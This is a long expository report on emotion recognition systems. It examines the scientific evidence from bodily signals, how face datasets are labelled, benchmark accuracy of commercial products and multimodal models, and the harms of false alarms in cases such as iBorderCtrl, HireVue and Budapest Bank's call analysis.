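Wong and colleagues also found that people other than the speaker often supply or check the labels. A system trained on such labels learns which emotions other people perceive, even if its makers say it detects what the speaker feels. Although arousal is easier to hear than specific emotions, more than 90% of the papers that used the IEMOCAP dataset predicted categories such as "angry" or "sad", while at most about a fifth used any one of its broader scales, such as pleasantness or arousal.

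Wong and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a few datasets lets researchers compare their results directly. The audit covers published research, whereas a company may have thousands of hours of real calls to train on. Using real calls would solve the problem of acted emotion, but not the problem with the labels, unless someone also asked the callers what they had felt.

### Heart rate, sweat and breathing

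The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, the sweat glands and much of breathing, mostly without conscious intention. Researchers track its activity by measuring heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats because sweat helps skin carry a small electric current. If each emotion had its own bodily pattern, these signals could identify an emotion a person was hiding.

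Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 adults. Experimenters brought on an emotion with methods such as films or imagined scenes, and measured how the body changed from its resting state. The "fingerprint" hypothesis predicts a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion. The "population" hypothesis, which follows from the theory of Barrett, one of the paper's two senior authors, predicts that the body's response depends on what the person needs to do in the situation, so it differs between shouting in anger and freezing in anger.

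The table gives some of the average changes from rest, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, .2 is small, .5 is medium and .8 is large.

| Emotion the experimenters aimed for | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses | Breathing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | .52 | .45 | 1.47 |
| Fear | .49 | .61 | .91 |
| Sadness | .36 | .45 | .41 |
| Happiness | .33 | .50 | .47 |
| Disgust | .07 | .48 | .08 |
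| None (neutral) | .21 | .15 | −.09 |

Siegel and colleagues found no change that was specific to one emotion. Skin conductance responses rose by a similar amount in all five emotions. The apparent exception, breathing in anger, is based on five samples with 109 people in total. Results varied widely between those samples, and the margin of error overlaps with the one for fear.

If the readings form bell curves of equal width, these averages roughly mean that an angry person's heart would beat faster than a resting person's in about 64 of 100 random pairings, and faster than a frightened person's in about 51.

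Several signals together might identify an emotion even if no single signal can, so Siegel and colleagues also trained a program to sort the studies' results into the five emotions and neutral. It got 31.5% right, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six categories. It did best on anger, but almost half of its anger predictions were wrong. The test was seriously limited because most studies had recorded only a few signals, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values.

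### The case for distinct patterns

Robert Levenson, who has worked with Ekman, argues that laboratory methods are often too weak. A photograph of a snake may not produce much fear, so the fear pattern may appear only in stronger situations. He also thinks researchers need to measure the gut, which is very hard. Siegel and colleagues found that differences in study quality, such as rigour, explained 5% of the variation for anger and 4% for happiness. This counts against the idea that sloppy experiments hide a clear pattern, but it doesn't rule out that nearly all laboratory emotions are too mild.

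Others report that they have already found the patterns. Kreibig and Friedman each argued this in 2010 reviews. Stephens and colleagues (2010) and Kragel and LaBar (2013) each trained programs that used bodily signals to tell emotions apart within a single experiment. Siegel and colleagues reply that the patterns in those two experiments did not match, although both used the same films and music. They add that a pattern that sorts cases successfully may be only a statistical summary, just as the average middle-class American family had 3.13 members in 2014, though no actual family did.

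This reply is fair as a point about theory, but it matters less to an engineer, who could use a statistical summary as long as it worked. The failure to match is the bigger problem, since a product has to work outside the experiment that produced it. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how such results can look better than they are. Researchers typically choose films or music that separate the emotions as cleanly as possible, then give the program the emotion labels and use it to find differences.

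A later study, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions and manifest in basal*, avoided part of this problem by looking for recurring bodily states that could appear at any point while people watched emotional video clips. The states still clustered in some clips more than others, which is some evidence for distinct patterns. But the participants, all healthy older adults, saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or some other feature of the session may have contributed to the clustering.

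Bodily signals may also be more informative about one person than about people in general. That would fit the finding stated in the title of Northeastern University's *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, and it matches what van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri found for voices.

### Does combining signals solve the problem?

When one signal is weak evidence of emotion, vendors can add another. This helps only if the second signal carries new information. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 callers are angry, and 60% of the angry callers but only 20% of the others speak loudly. Then 60 angry callers and 180 others are loud, so a loud caller has a 25% chance of being angry. Now add a heart sensor that goes off at the same rates. If the two signals are independent within each group, 36 angry callers and 36 others will trigger both, so a caller who triggers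 both has a 50% chance of being angry. If both signals just follow arousal, the same 240 callers will trigger both, and the chance stays at 25%.

Bodily signals seem closer to the second case. When Siegel and colleagues filled in the missing values in their data, two factors accounted for 87% of the variation across all the measures, compared with five for random data with the same gaps. The researchers did not identify the two factors, though arousal is an obvious candidate for one.

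The body might also show how pleasant a feeling is. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links skin conductance and pupil size to arousal, and heart rate and facial muscle activity to pleasantness. In Siegel's data, though, heart rate rose about as much in happiness as in sadness, which makes it a doubtful guide to pleasantness. Even perfect measures of arousal and pleasantness would not separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

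Combining sensors does help when one picks up what another misses. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR via Fusion of Facial Images*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) studied people wearing virtual-reality headsets, which hide the eyes and brows. They filmed the lower face and placed muscle sensors inside the headset, so each source covered a part of the face that the other covered poorly. Video alone scored 41%, the muscle sensors alone 43% and the two together 51% on a measure that balances missed cases against false ones, averaged over seven categories.

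But the 20 participants were copying photographs of expressions after reading the emotion's name. Although the researchers asked them to summon the feeling first, the label was not based on participants' reports of what they felt. The final test used only two people. So the experiment supports the claim that two sensors describe a face better than one, but leaves open whether they reveal what someone feels.

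For a bank, the most useful addition might be the caller's words rather than another bodily signal. If a caller says that she has paid the same charge twice and wants her money back, the bank learns something about her situation that it could not learn from her heart rate or loudness.

### Could one standard of proof suit all three?

Faces, voices and heart rate are unreliable for different reasons. People adjust their faces to an audience. Voices vary with language, culture and speaker, and a silent person provides no vocal evidence. Heart rate is harder to control, but it also rises when someone climbs stairs. The AI Act nevertheless puts all three under one definition.

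A single pass mark, such as 70% reliability, would suit voice and body products badly because it would ignore false alarms and treat "this person is aroused" and "this person is angry" as equally hard to show. It could work better to require every seller to provide evidence for the exact claim it makes, from the kinds of people and situations in which customers will use the product. The maker of a wristband that claims to detect arousal might meet that rule by showing that it can tell stress from exercise. If the company sold the same wristband as an anger detector, it would have to show that the device can tell anger from fear, and Siegel's averages suggest that it would struggle. The seller of call-centre software would need spontaneous calls in the languages its customers speak, and some evidence of what the callers felt beyond listeners' opinions.

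## What do emotion recognition systems measure, and how well?

A vendor that has to prove its claim will usually offer an accuracy figure. The figure's meaning depends on the answers the vendor scored the system against, and engineers decide those answers when they assemble the data.

### From a recording to a score

Engineers who build an emotion recognition system usually collect recordings, attach a reference label to each one, train a model to predict the labels, and then run the model on new people.

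FER2013, a widely used set of 35,887 small greyscale photographs of faces, shows how the first two steps can work. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) reports that the dataset's creators searched Google for images using 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", together with words for gender, age or ethnicity. They kept the first 1,000 results for each search. Human checkers then removed pictures that did not seem to fit, and the organizers sorted the rest into seven categories. A face labelled "anger" is therefore one that Google returned for a word like "enraged" and that a checker let through, without anyone asking the person pictured what they felt.

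Other datasets get their labels from actors or paid raters. An actor's label records the emotion the actor was told to show, and a rater's label records what the rater saw. Neither records what the person felt, and the model cannot learn that later because it trains only on the pictures and their labels. The system's output uses the same words as the labels, so a rater's "angry" appears as "angry" on a customer's screen, where it looks like a statement about what the person being filmed feels.

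In the third step, the model (nowadays a neural network) gives each category a probability, and training adjusts the model until the labelled category tends to get the highest probability. In the fourth step, the trained model gives each category a probability for new faces. Commercial products typically score each frame of a video, and the user or the software combines the scores into one answer.

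*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a finished system of this kind, used in the art installation RIOT. A visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face, and the story changes with the emotions the software detects. The researchers rebuilt the software using three face datasets, including FER+, a version of FER2013 relabelled by paid raters. When the film reacts to a visitor's "anger", it does so because the visitor's face resembles faces that strangers labelled angry.

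### Ten raters and one face

Suppose ten raters look at a photograph of a woman with lowered brows. Six say she is angry and four say she is focused. Most face datasets keep one label per picture, usually the most common answer, so they would record this picture as "angry", just as if all ten had agreed.

A model that answers "angry" scores 100% on this picture, while the ten raters, scored the same way, average 60%. The model can therefore outscore the people whose answers determined the label by predicting what most of them will say. If the woman was actually concentrating on a contract, the four raters whose answers were discarded were right about her, and the model is scored as correct even though it is wrong.

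Majority voting also affects what the model learns. A common way to train a model is to penalise it by this amount:

penalty = −[p(angry) × ln q(angry) + p(focused) × ln q(focused)]

Here q is the model's probability for a category, and p is that category's share of the label. p(angry) is 1 with majority voting and 0.6 if the engineers keep all ten answers.

| Model's output | Benchmark result | Penalty, majority label | Penalty, all ten answers |
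| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% angry, 1% focused | Correct | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% angry, 40% focused | Correct | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 40% angry, 60% focused | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.75 |

When a model is trained on the majority label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the model becomes more certain, so training pushes it towards reporting 100% angry. Training on all ten answers instead makes the penalty smallest when the model reports 60% and 40%, matching the raters' split. Both models get full marks on the benchmark. Inoshita (2026) concludes more generally in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that a system's high confidence is no evidence that it has recovered what an expression means.

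A different panel might have produced a different label. If 60% of all possible raters would say "angry" and the rest "focused", a new panel of ten has about a 17% chance of a majority for "focused" and a 20% chance of a tie.

Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft describe how they made FER+ in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016). They first stopped collecting answers for a face once two raters agreed, but the labels were poor, so they paid for ten answers per face. In a sample of 10,000 faces, the majority of three raters matched the majority of all ten only 46% of the time. The figure was about 67% with five raters and above 80% with seven.

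They then trained the same network in four ways. The two methods that made full use of the spread of answers were over one percentage point more accurate than majority voting, even though the test counted only the majority answer as correct. So keeping the disagreement in the training labels can help even a developer who cares only about benchmark accuracy.

The list of options also affects the labels. Raters for FER+ had to pick one of eight: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. The four raters who thought the woman was focused would have had to choose something else, perhaps "neutral", and the dataset would not have recorded their actual judgment.

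### Scores on the older datasets

Software has outscored people on the FER2013 dataset since the 2013 contest that introduced it. The winner scored 71%, while Goodfellow and colleagues estimated from a small experiment that people match the labels about 65% of the time. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) measured people again and got 58%. By 2020 the best published result was 75%, from several networks combined, according to *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020). *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) reported 73% for a single network. These scores are dated, but they show that beating people on such a test doesn't require much understanding of emotion. The networks could learn from tens of thousands of examples how the dataset's makers sorted faces, while the people presumably had few or none.

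Human scores are low partly because raters disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* found values between .42 and .57 for three face datasets, including FER2013.

In AffectNet, another popular set of faces from the internet, only one person labelled each image, so the labels cannot show how often raters would have disagreed. For *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) had 13 people relabel a selection of difficult faces, and the answers shifted significantly towards "neutral" and "happy". Networks trained fully on the original labels did not predict how the 13 people voted, while networks trained only a little did much better. The longer training probably taught the networks the original annotators' habits,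 which would raise their score on AffectNet but make them worse at predicting what people in general see.

An overall score can also hide large differences between emotions. The best network that Barsoum and colleagues trained matched the majority label for 94% of happy faces and 82% of angry ones. It recognised only 26% of disgusted faces and labelled 58% of them angry. The researchers attribute this to how few faces in the training data were labelled "disgust". A company that used such a network to find angry customers would also flag many who looked disgusted.

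### Eight commercial products against human judges

Scores on research datasets come mostly from the people who built the model. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) instead tested products that anyone could buy or license, from companies including Microsoft, Affectiva and VicarVision. The test used 937 short videos. In 467, people posed one of the six usual emotions on instruction. The other 470 showed students' spontaneous reactions to scenes from films and television. Fourteen people watched all the videos and, for each one, chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion".

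The human judges were right 72% of the time and the products 54% on average. Emotient's Facet did best, at 62%, followed by VicarVision's FaceReader at 57%, Microsoft's product at 53%, Affectiva's at 50% and CrowdEmotion's at 48%. Agreement was also lower among the products (a kappa of .47) than among the judges (.58), so a customer who switched vendors could get different answers about the same face.

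On the posed videos, the two best products came close to the human judges. Most products did worse on the spontaneous ones. Dupré and colleagues suggest that developers had trained them mainly on posed faces, which are more intense and more alike. Earlier studies they cite fit this explanation. FaceReader had scored 89% on photographs of posed expressions. Facet scored 97% on similar photographs but 63% on videos of people imitating real-life expressions. The sharpest drop was in a study of CERT, the forerunner of Facet, which recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%.

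In the spontaneous half of the test, the reference labels were the unvalidated opinions of the people who built the database. That may have favoured the human judges, who were trying to match another human opinion. This half also had 196 videos of happiness but only three of anger, so the study provides almost no evidence of how well these products detected spontaneous anger, which Budapest Bank wanted to find in voices.

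People outperformed machines in some comparisons, but not all. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, people and a machine both scored about 65%, and both did better with posed expressions than spontaneous ones. The products Dupré and colleagues tested are also from an older generation. Apple bought Emotient, and Facet was already off the market when the study appeared.

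### Multimodal models

A company can now give a photograph or video to a multimodal model and ask what the person seems to feel, so it no longer needs a specialised product to label faces. Multimodal models are general-purpose AI models that take images, audio or video as well as text. The review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) describes a shift in research since 2023 from specialised face classifiers to these models.

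Researchers test these systems on old face datasets, video and speech collections, and psychological tests made for people. Scores vary widely. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models about 11,000 pictures from four face datasets and asked them to choose from seven or eight labels. The table shows the best score on each dataset, with OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison.

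| Dataset | Best model | Its accuracy | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAF-DB | InternVL3-38B | 79% | 23% |
| FER+ | LLaVA-Next-Llama3-8B | 72% | 35% |
| AffectNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 13% |
| SFEW 2.0 | LLaVA-Next-34B | 48% | 18% |

GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o did badly mainly because they tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. That might be a sensible answer to give a customer, but it lowers their scores on a benchmark that requires an emotion. The other models' scores are less poor than they look, because the annotators in *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* scored only 53% on SFEW, a set of film stills.

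Small networks trained on a particular dataset can still do better on it than general models. Microsoft's 2016 network matched the label on 82% to 94% of the FER+ faces marked neutral, happy, surprised or angry, but did much worse on the rarer emotions. The 2025 survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* likewise found that general models did worse than specialised ones on video, and that extra training on emotional material narrowed the gap.

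*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) found that GPT-4o averaged 90% on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, while more than 17,000 people averaged 71%. The test has 36 photographs of the area around the eyes, each with four words to choose from. On a newer version with more racially diverse faces, GPT-4o scored 83% and people 62%. People at the 97th percentile scored four or five points below GPT-4o's 97th-percentile run, though the very best people beat its best run on both tests. The original test dates from 2001, so GPT-4o may have seen the pictures and answers in training. That is less likely for the newer version, which appeared in 2024, and GPT-4o's lead on it was just as large.

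Groups of people still did better than groups of GPT-4o runs. When Akben and colleagues took the most popular answer in each group, their statistical model estimated accuracy on the original test at 99.8% for the human groups and 95.9% for the GPT-4o groups. The human groups also scored higher on the newer version, with 96.0% against 92.4%. People make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a vote, while runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. The human groups' 99.8% also suggests that the "correct" answer on the original test is nearly always the most popular one.

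### Beating a second expert

The best evidence that models now match trained raters comes from finer judgements of faces. Four psychology experts rated each of the 2,500 computer-generated portraits in EmoNet-Face-HQ for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7. The benchmark paper concluded, however, that general-purpose models that accept images did no better on average than guessing.

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, show that the instructions caused much of this failure. The standard prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that saw three had to make up 22 more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −.001 with that prompt and .432 with another that had no such rule. (The scores are a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

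Hallmen and colleagues then asked 11 models that anyone can download one yes-or-no question per emotion, and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes". They focused on the five emotions the experts agreed on most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Agreement between two experts averaged .468. Agreement between the models and an individual expert was .553, and all 11 models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did.

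Part of this lead comes from the same effect as in the ten-rater example. A model that has learned the typical answer will agree with any one expert more often than a colleague with her own quirks will. The researchers therefore set a harder test. They averaged three experts' ratings and compared the average with the fourth expert's, which gave .563. Only one model was clearly above that level, and six were clearly below it. The lead also depends on a statistical step that converts the models' probabilities to the experts' scale. Without it, only two models were clearly ahead of a second expert.

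Anger was an exception, with the models and the experts averaging about the same (.458 and .468). Across all 40 emotions, the experts agreed with one another at only .20, so matching an expert is a low standard for many of them. For example, the experts gave one face scores of 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief.

### From acted speech to parliament

Speech systems also do better on acted recordings. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, Licht (2025) tested models on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of 24 actors speaking one of two sentences about dogs or children, either neutrally or with various emotions. Ten people had rated the intensity of each clip. Their average rating has an estimated reliability, or consistency, of .74, so about a quarter of its variation is noise. The best model, Qwen 3 Omni, reached a correlation of .715 with the average rating, or .83 after correcting for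 that noise. Licht describes this as close to human reliability.

The models did much worse on speeches from the Canadian House of Commons. The best correlation was .456, or about .50 after the correction, even though the human ratings were, if anything, more consistent than those for the actors. The task was only to judge arousal, which is easier to hear than the kind of emotion. A vendor could quote a near-human score from RAVDESS for a model that matches human ratings of real speakers only loosely.

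Ordinary callers' words and tone may also conflict, as when someone says "great" in a flat voice. Even people find these cases hard to judge. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two raters heard 180 recordings, read the transcripts and decided whether the words and the voice conflicted. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of .46.

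### Do the models reproduce disagreement?

A model could in principle report that six people in ten would call a face angry and four would call it focused, which would be more informative and more honest than just "angry". Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Chehre*, tested whether current models can do this. They asked 203 people to act out 40 emojis on video and transferred the movements to artificial faces to protect the performers' privacy. About 30 viewers judged each of the 2,111 videos. Although the viewers were mostly students aged about 20 at one North American university, they often disagreed. Their agreement on the best label was .305, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

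The researchers first asked each model to pick, from a short list, the label that viewers had rated highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it for 43.5% of the videos and GPT-5.6-Terra for 42.7%. There is no score for individual people on the same task, but viewers disagreed so much that many of them would have missed the top label too. GPT-5.6-Terra was also at a disadvantage because it saw still frames and had its reasoning setting turned off.

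For the second task, the researchers ran each model 25 times on the same video and compared the spread of its ratings with the spread among viewers. They either repeated the same prompt or used "personas", telling the model to answer as, for example, a friendly and submissive person. On the most ambiguous videos, a single fixed answer from GPT-5.6-Terra resembled the ratings of 28% of viewers. Repetition raised this to 40% and personas to 56%. Qwen2.5-Omni, a much smaller model, reached 76% through repetition alone, so the model that best picks the popular answer isn't necessarily the best at showing how opinions differ. No model fully reproduced the variety among viewers.

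This weakness also appears in systems that don't read faces. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports it in its title for models that judge emotion in text. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found it in a task that didn't involve emotion, where people and models decided whether a picture supported a sentence. The models' uncertainty only weakly followed people's. The people in that study were usually confident even when they disagreed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from real differences in interpretation rather than guessing.

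### The face or the scene?

Viewers in the study of professional actors relied more on the written scenario than on the face. A multimodal model given a whole photograph could likewise rely on the setting and, for example, label someone sad because the picture contains a coffin.

Most of the tests above rule this out by removing the scene. The Eyes Test shows a strip of the face, the portraits in EmoNet-Face-HQ are close-ups, and the artificial faces in *Chehre* have a white background. Good scores on these tests must therefore come from the face or head. But the tests do not show what the same models rely on when they analyze footage of a shop, a classroom or a street. Hallmen and colleagues say their method remains untested on pictures where the scene matters.

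Licht masked the surroundings and cleaned up the sound in the parliamentary videos. The models did not systematically improve, so visual clutter and noise do not fully explain their poor scores. The models were better at judging whether a speech was positive or negative from the transcript than from the video, which suggests that they extract more information from words than from faces and voices. But words are a poor guide to arousal. When one group rated the speeches from transcripts and another from video, their arousal ratings correlated at only .12.

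An emotion recognition system can legitimately use the scene around a face, and doing so may well make it more accurate. But if its high score for detecting grief depends on cues such as a coffin in the picture, that score is not evidence that the face reveals grief.

### Which claim do the scores support?

Multimodal models now beat most people at choosing the expected word to describe a pair of eyes. They can rate several emotions in a portrait as well as a psychologist, and they come close to human raters at judging the intensity of emotion in acted speech. These results support the claim that a model can predict perceived emotion, at least in clear pictures and acted recordings. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a call centre trainee who wants to know how she comes across to customers needs the opinion of typical listeners.

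The results do not support claims about what people feel. The portraits in EmoNet-Face-HQ depict people who do not exist, so there were no real feelings for the models or the experts to identify. None of these tests checked what a person did next, such as closing an account. A bank that wants to establish whether a caller raised her voice can do so with a sound meter alone.

Perceived emotion is useful evidence of felt emotion, and people rely on it every day, but a model that copies viewers' judgments perfectly also copies their mistakes. If viewers are right half the time when they call a person angry, the model will be right half the time too, even if it scores 100% on the benchmark. A model trained on people's own reports might identify feelings better than viewers do, but it would lose points on these benchmarks every time it correctly disagreed with the majority of viewers.

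## What harm does mistaken emotion inference do?

A wrong label usually causes harm when someone acts on it. The amount of harm depends on how many people the system wrongly flags and what happens to them afterwards. The number of people wrongly flagged is easy to underestimate when the system is designed to detect something rare.

### False alarms

Suppose an airport uses cameras to look for hostile passengers, and 100 of the 10,000 people who walk past are hostile. The system flags 80 of the hostile people and misses the other 20. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless people, or 990, so only about 7% of the people it flags are hostile.

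The general formula is Bayes' rule again, with the bottom line written out:

share of flagged people who are hostile = (b × s) ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

b is the base rate, s is the reliability and f is the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. In the table, s is always 80% and f is always 10%, and only b changes.

| Hostile people per 10,000 | Hostile people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are hostile |
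| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

A developer who tests the system on equal numbers of hostile and harmless people, as in the last row, can truthfully report that 89% of the flags were right. At an airport where one passenger in 1,000 is hostile, more than 99% of the same system's flags would be wrong.

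Catching all 100 hostile people in the original example would raise the share of flagged people who are hostile only from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise that share to 45%.

The system still has some value if only 7% of the people it flags are hostile. Guards who can't question 10,000 passengers might manage 1,070, and each of those is seven times as likely to be hostile as the average passenger. Using the system could be worthwhile if the extra check is one polite question. It is much harder to defend if a flag means a missed flight or an entry in a police database, because 990 harmless people would go through that so that guards could find 80 hostile ones.

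### A lie detector for the EU's borders

The European Union paid €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a 2016–2019 research project on this kind of screening. A traveller at home would answer questions from an animated border guard by webcam. Software would score the answers for deception, and a human guard would see the result when the traveller reached the border.

The lie detector relied on emotion inference. Its developers assumed that stress, mental effort and delight at fooling someone affect how a liar's face moves. The software tracked 38 features, such as whether the left eye was half closed, and a neural network looked for combinations associated with lying.

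O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, tested a deception-detection network on 32 people. The 17 assigned to lie received false identities and packed a suitcase containing a forbidden item, such as soap powder posing as drugs. The other 15 packed ordinary holiday things and told the truth. All of them then answered 13 questions, spoken by a synthetic voice alongside a still picture of a border guard. The researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, repeating this for nine different pairs. On average, it was right about 74% of the time for deceptive participants and 76% for truthful ones.

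Accuracy for individual participants varied widely around the averages, from 10% to 100% for the deceptive ones and from 38% to 100% for the truthful ones. It rose above 95% when the network had already seen other footage of the same person, so the network had partly learned how particular people behave. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say that they had too little data and an unbalanced mix of participants, with only three women in the truthful group.

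The best argument for lie-detection software is that human observers tire and disagree, while a network can combine many small signals that mean nothing separately. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) reports that people who judge lies from behaviour do little better than chance, but it finds no support for the software's assumptions that facial movements reveal emotions, that emotions reveal lying and that lying reveals guilt. Honest people also work hard to look honest when a lot depends on an interview.

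The same critique includes a calculation that uses the screening formula and assumes the developers' accuracy figures are correct. If 5% of travellers lie, the system would catch about 37 of the 50 liars in every 1,000 travellers and wrongly flag 232 honest people, so only 14% of the people it flagged would be lying. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, that share falls to 0.3%.

A reporter tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the software scored four of the answers as lies. That is about the number to expect from the developers' own results if the software misjudges a quarter of truthful answers. The wide spread in their test suggests that the mistakes would fall unevenly, so some honest travellers might pass every time while others would be judged to be lying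 on every trip.

Accounts of the trials conflict. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, describes extensive pilots in three countries and "promising" results, but gives no error rates. Johansson (2020), replying for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*, wrote that the trials had involved only project staff and that nobody had planned to pilot a working system. That reply is hard to reconcile with the final report or with the reporter's experience.

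Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. EU courts ruled in 2021 and 2023 that commercial interests justified withholding details of the technology, including its false positives. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission conceded that the project had never worked out its error rate or whether some groups fared worse. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* notes that the pilot results were still secret more than five years after the project ended.

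No lie or emotion detectors were in use at EU borders in 2024, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024). None of these accounts describes guards turning a traveller away because of a score. But as The Intercept points out, most such travellers would never learn that the test had played a part.

### Why people act on a score

A wrong score can cause harm only if someone takes it seriously, which they might do partly because a number looks more objective than a guard's hunch. The iBorderCtrl report promised fewer "subjective errors by human agents". Shen (2026), in *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop*, describes an art installation that plays on this appearance of objectivity. Visitors see a percentage followed by the word "Happy", but the percentage is only the software's confidence that a person is in front of the camera.

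Shen collected no data from visitors, so the installation illustrates the problem but does not show that it occurs. Shen also cites Glickman and Sharot (2025), who report that repeated interaction with AI changes people's own judgements of emotion. That makes deference to AI more plausible, but recruiters and border guards may behave differently from people in an experiment. At the Hungarian border, the officer told The Intercept's reporter that her score called for further checks, but nobody carried them out. This is very little evidence either way, because it involved one officer in a voluntary trial.

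A recruiter may defer to hiring software without believing in it. HireVue, an American company, sells video interviews that employers mostly use at the start of hiring, when they have the most applicants. Candidates record answers to set questions, and software rates the answers. Until 2020, it rated facial movements, such as smiles and furrowed brows, as well as words and speech. *In re HireVue*, the privacy group EPIC's account of its 2019 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, cites HireVue's statement that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score. At 30%, a candidate whose face earned 40 points out of 100 instead of 80 would lose 12 points overall for the same answers.

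Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, said in SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* that employers generally saw candidates grouped in tiers and that some customers interviewed thousands of people a day. A recruiter can start with the top tier and fill the vacancies before reaching the rest, so a candidate in the bottom tier can miss out without anyone deciding they are unsuitable.

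Parker defended the software by arguing that nobody can interview 1,000 people the same way without it. Human interviewers are inconsistent and have biases of their own, whereas the software asks everyone the same questions and applies the same criteria. This is a serious argument for structured interviews, but not for including faces in the criteria.

HireVue's models looked for features of an interview that went with later job performance, so the company did not need to know what candidates felt. That link is a claim about behaviour that a company can check, and HireVue did. In *Industry leadership*, its chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), reported that for most jobs the visual analysis had a far weaker link to performance than the rest of the assessment, and that it added little once the software had analyzed the candidate's words. The visual analysis did correlate with performance in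 some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter.

The company dropped facial analysis from new assessments in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. Parker said another reason was that the feature "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". Existing assessments could keep using it until they came up for review, according to a report reposted by Low (2021).

HireVue also published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting, which found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors looked at one ready-made assessment for early-career applicants and said they had not examined the company's algorithms as a whole.

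Applicants sued HireVue in Illinois for collecting their biometric information without proper consent. A court let most of the claims in one case go ahead in February 2024, as Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue expands biometric privacy law to AI video interview platform* explains. In January 2026 three applicants dropped a proposed class action, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). These claims were about consent, so rulings on them would not have settled whether HireVue's scores were right.

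According to a report in the AI Incident Database, HireVue helped screen more than 6 million videos in 2020, although it only transcribed the answers in some of them. It isn't clear how many applicants missed out on a job because of their facial movements. They could hardly have known, because HireVue did not show them their scores, according to EPIC.

### Why it is hard to object

Mistaken emotion inferences are hard to correct. A birth certificate can show that the date of birth in someone's file is wrong, but a caller recorded as angry has no comparable proof that she wasn't. Denying it doesn't help much, since an angry person might deny it too.

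Nobody told Budapest Bank's callers that AI was analysing their emotions. The bank kept each result with the recording for 45 days. According to the EDPB summary, callers had no technical means of objecting, and the bank knew this when it planned the system. Its own impact assessment had found a high risk to callers' fundamental rights, but the bank did not put the listed safeguards into practice. The Hungarian authority added that the results of such AI are hard to confirm and may be biased.

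The same mistake could have harmed an employee more than a customer. A calm customer whom the software ranked as angry might have received a puzzling phone call. The employee who took the original call might have received a worse rating, since the bank also used the results to judge its staff. The employee would have been no more able than the customer to show that the software was wrong. The published summaries do not mention anyone who lost money or a job.

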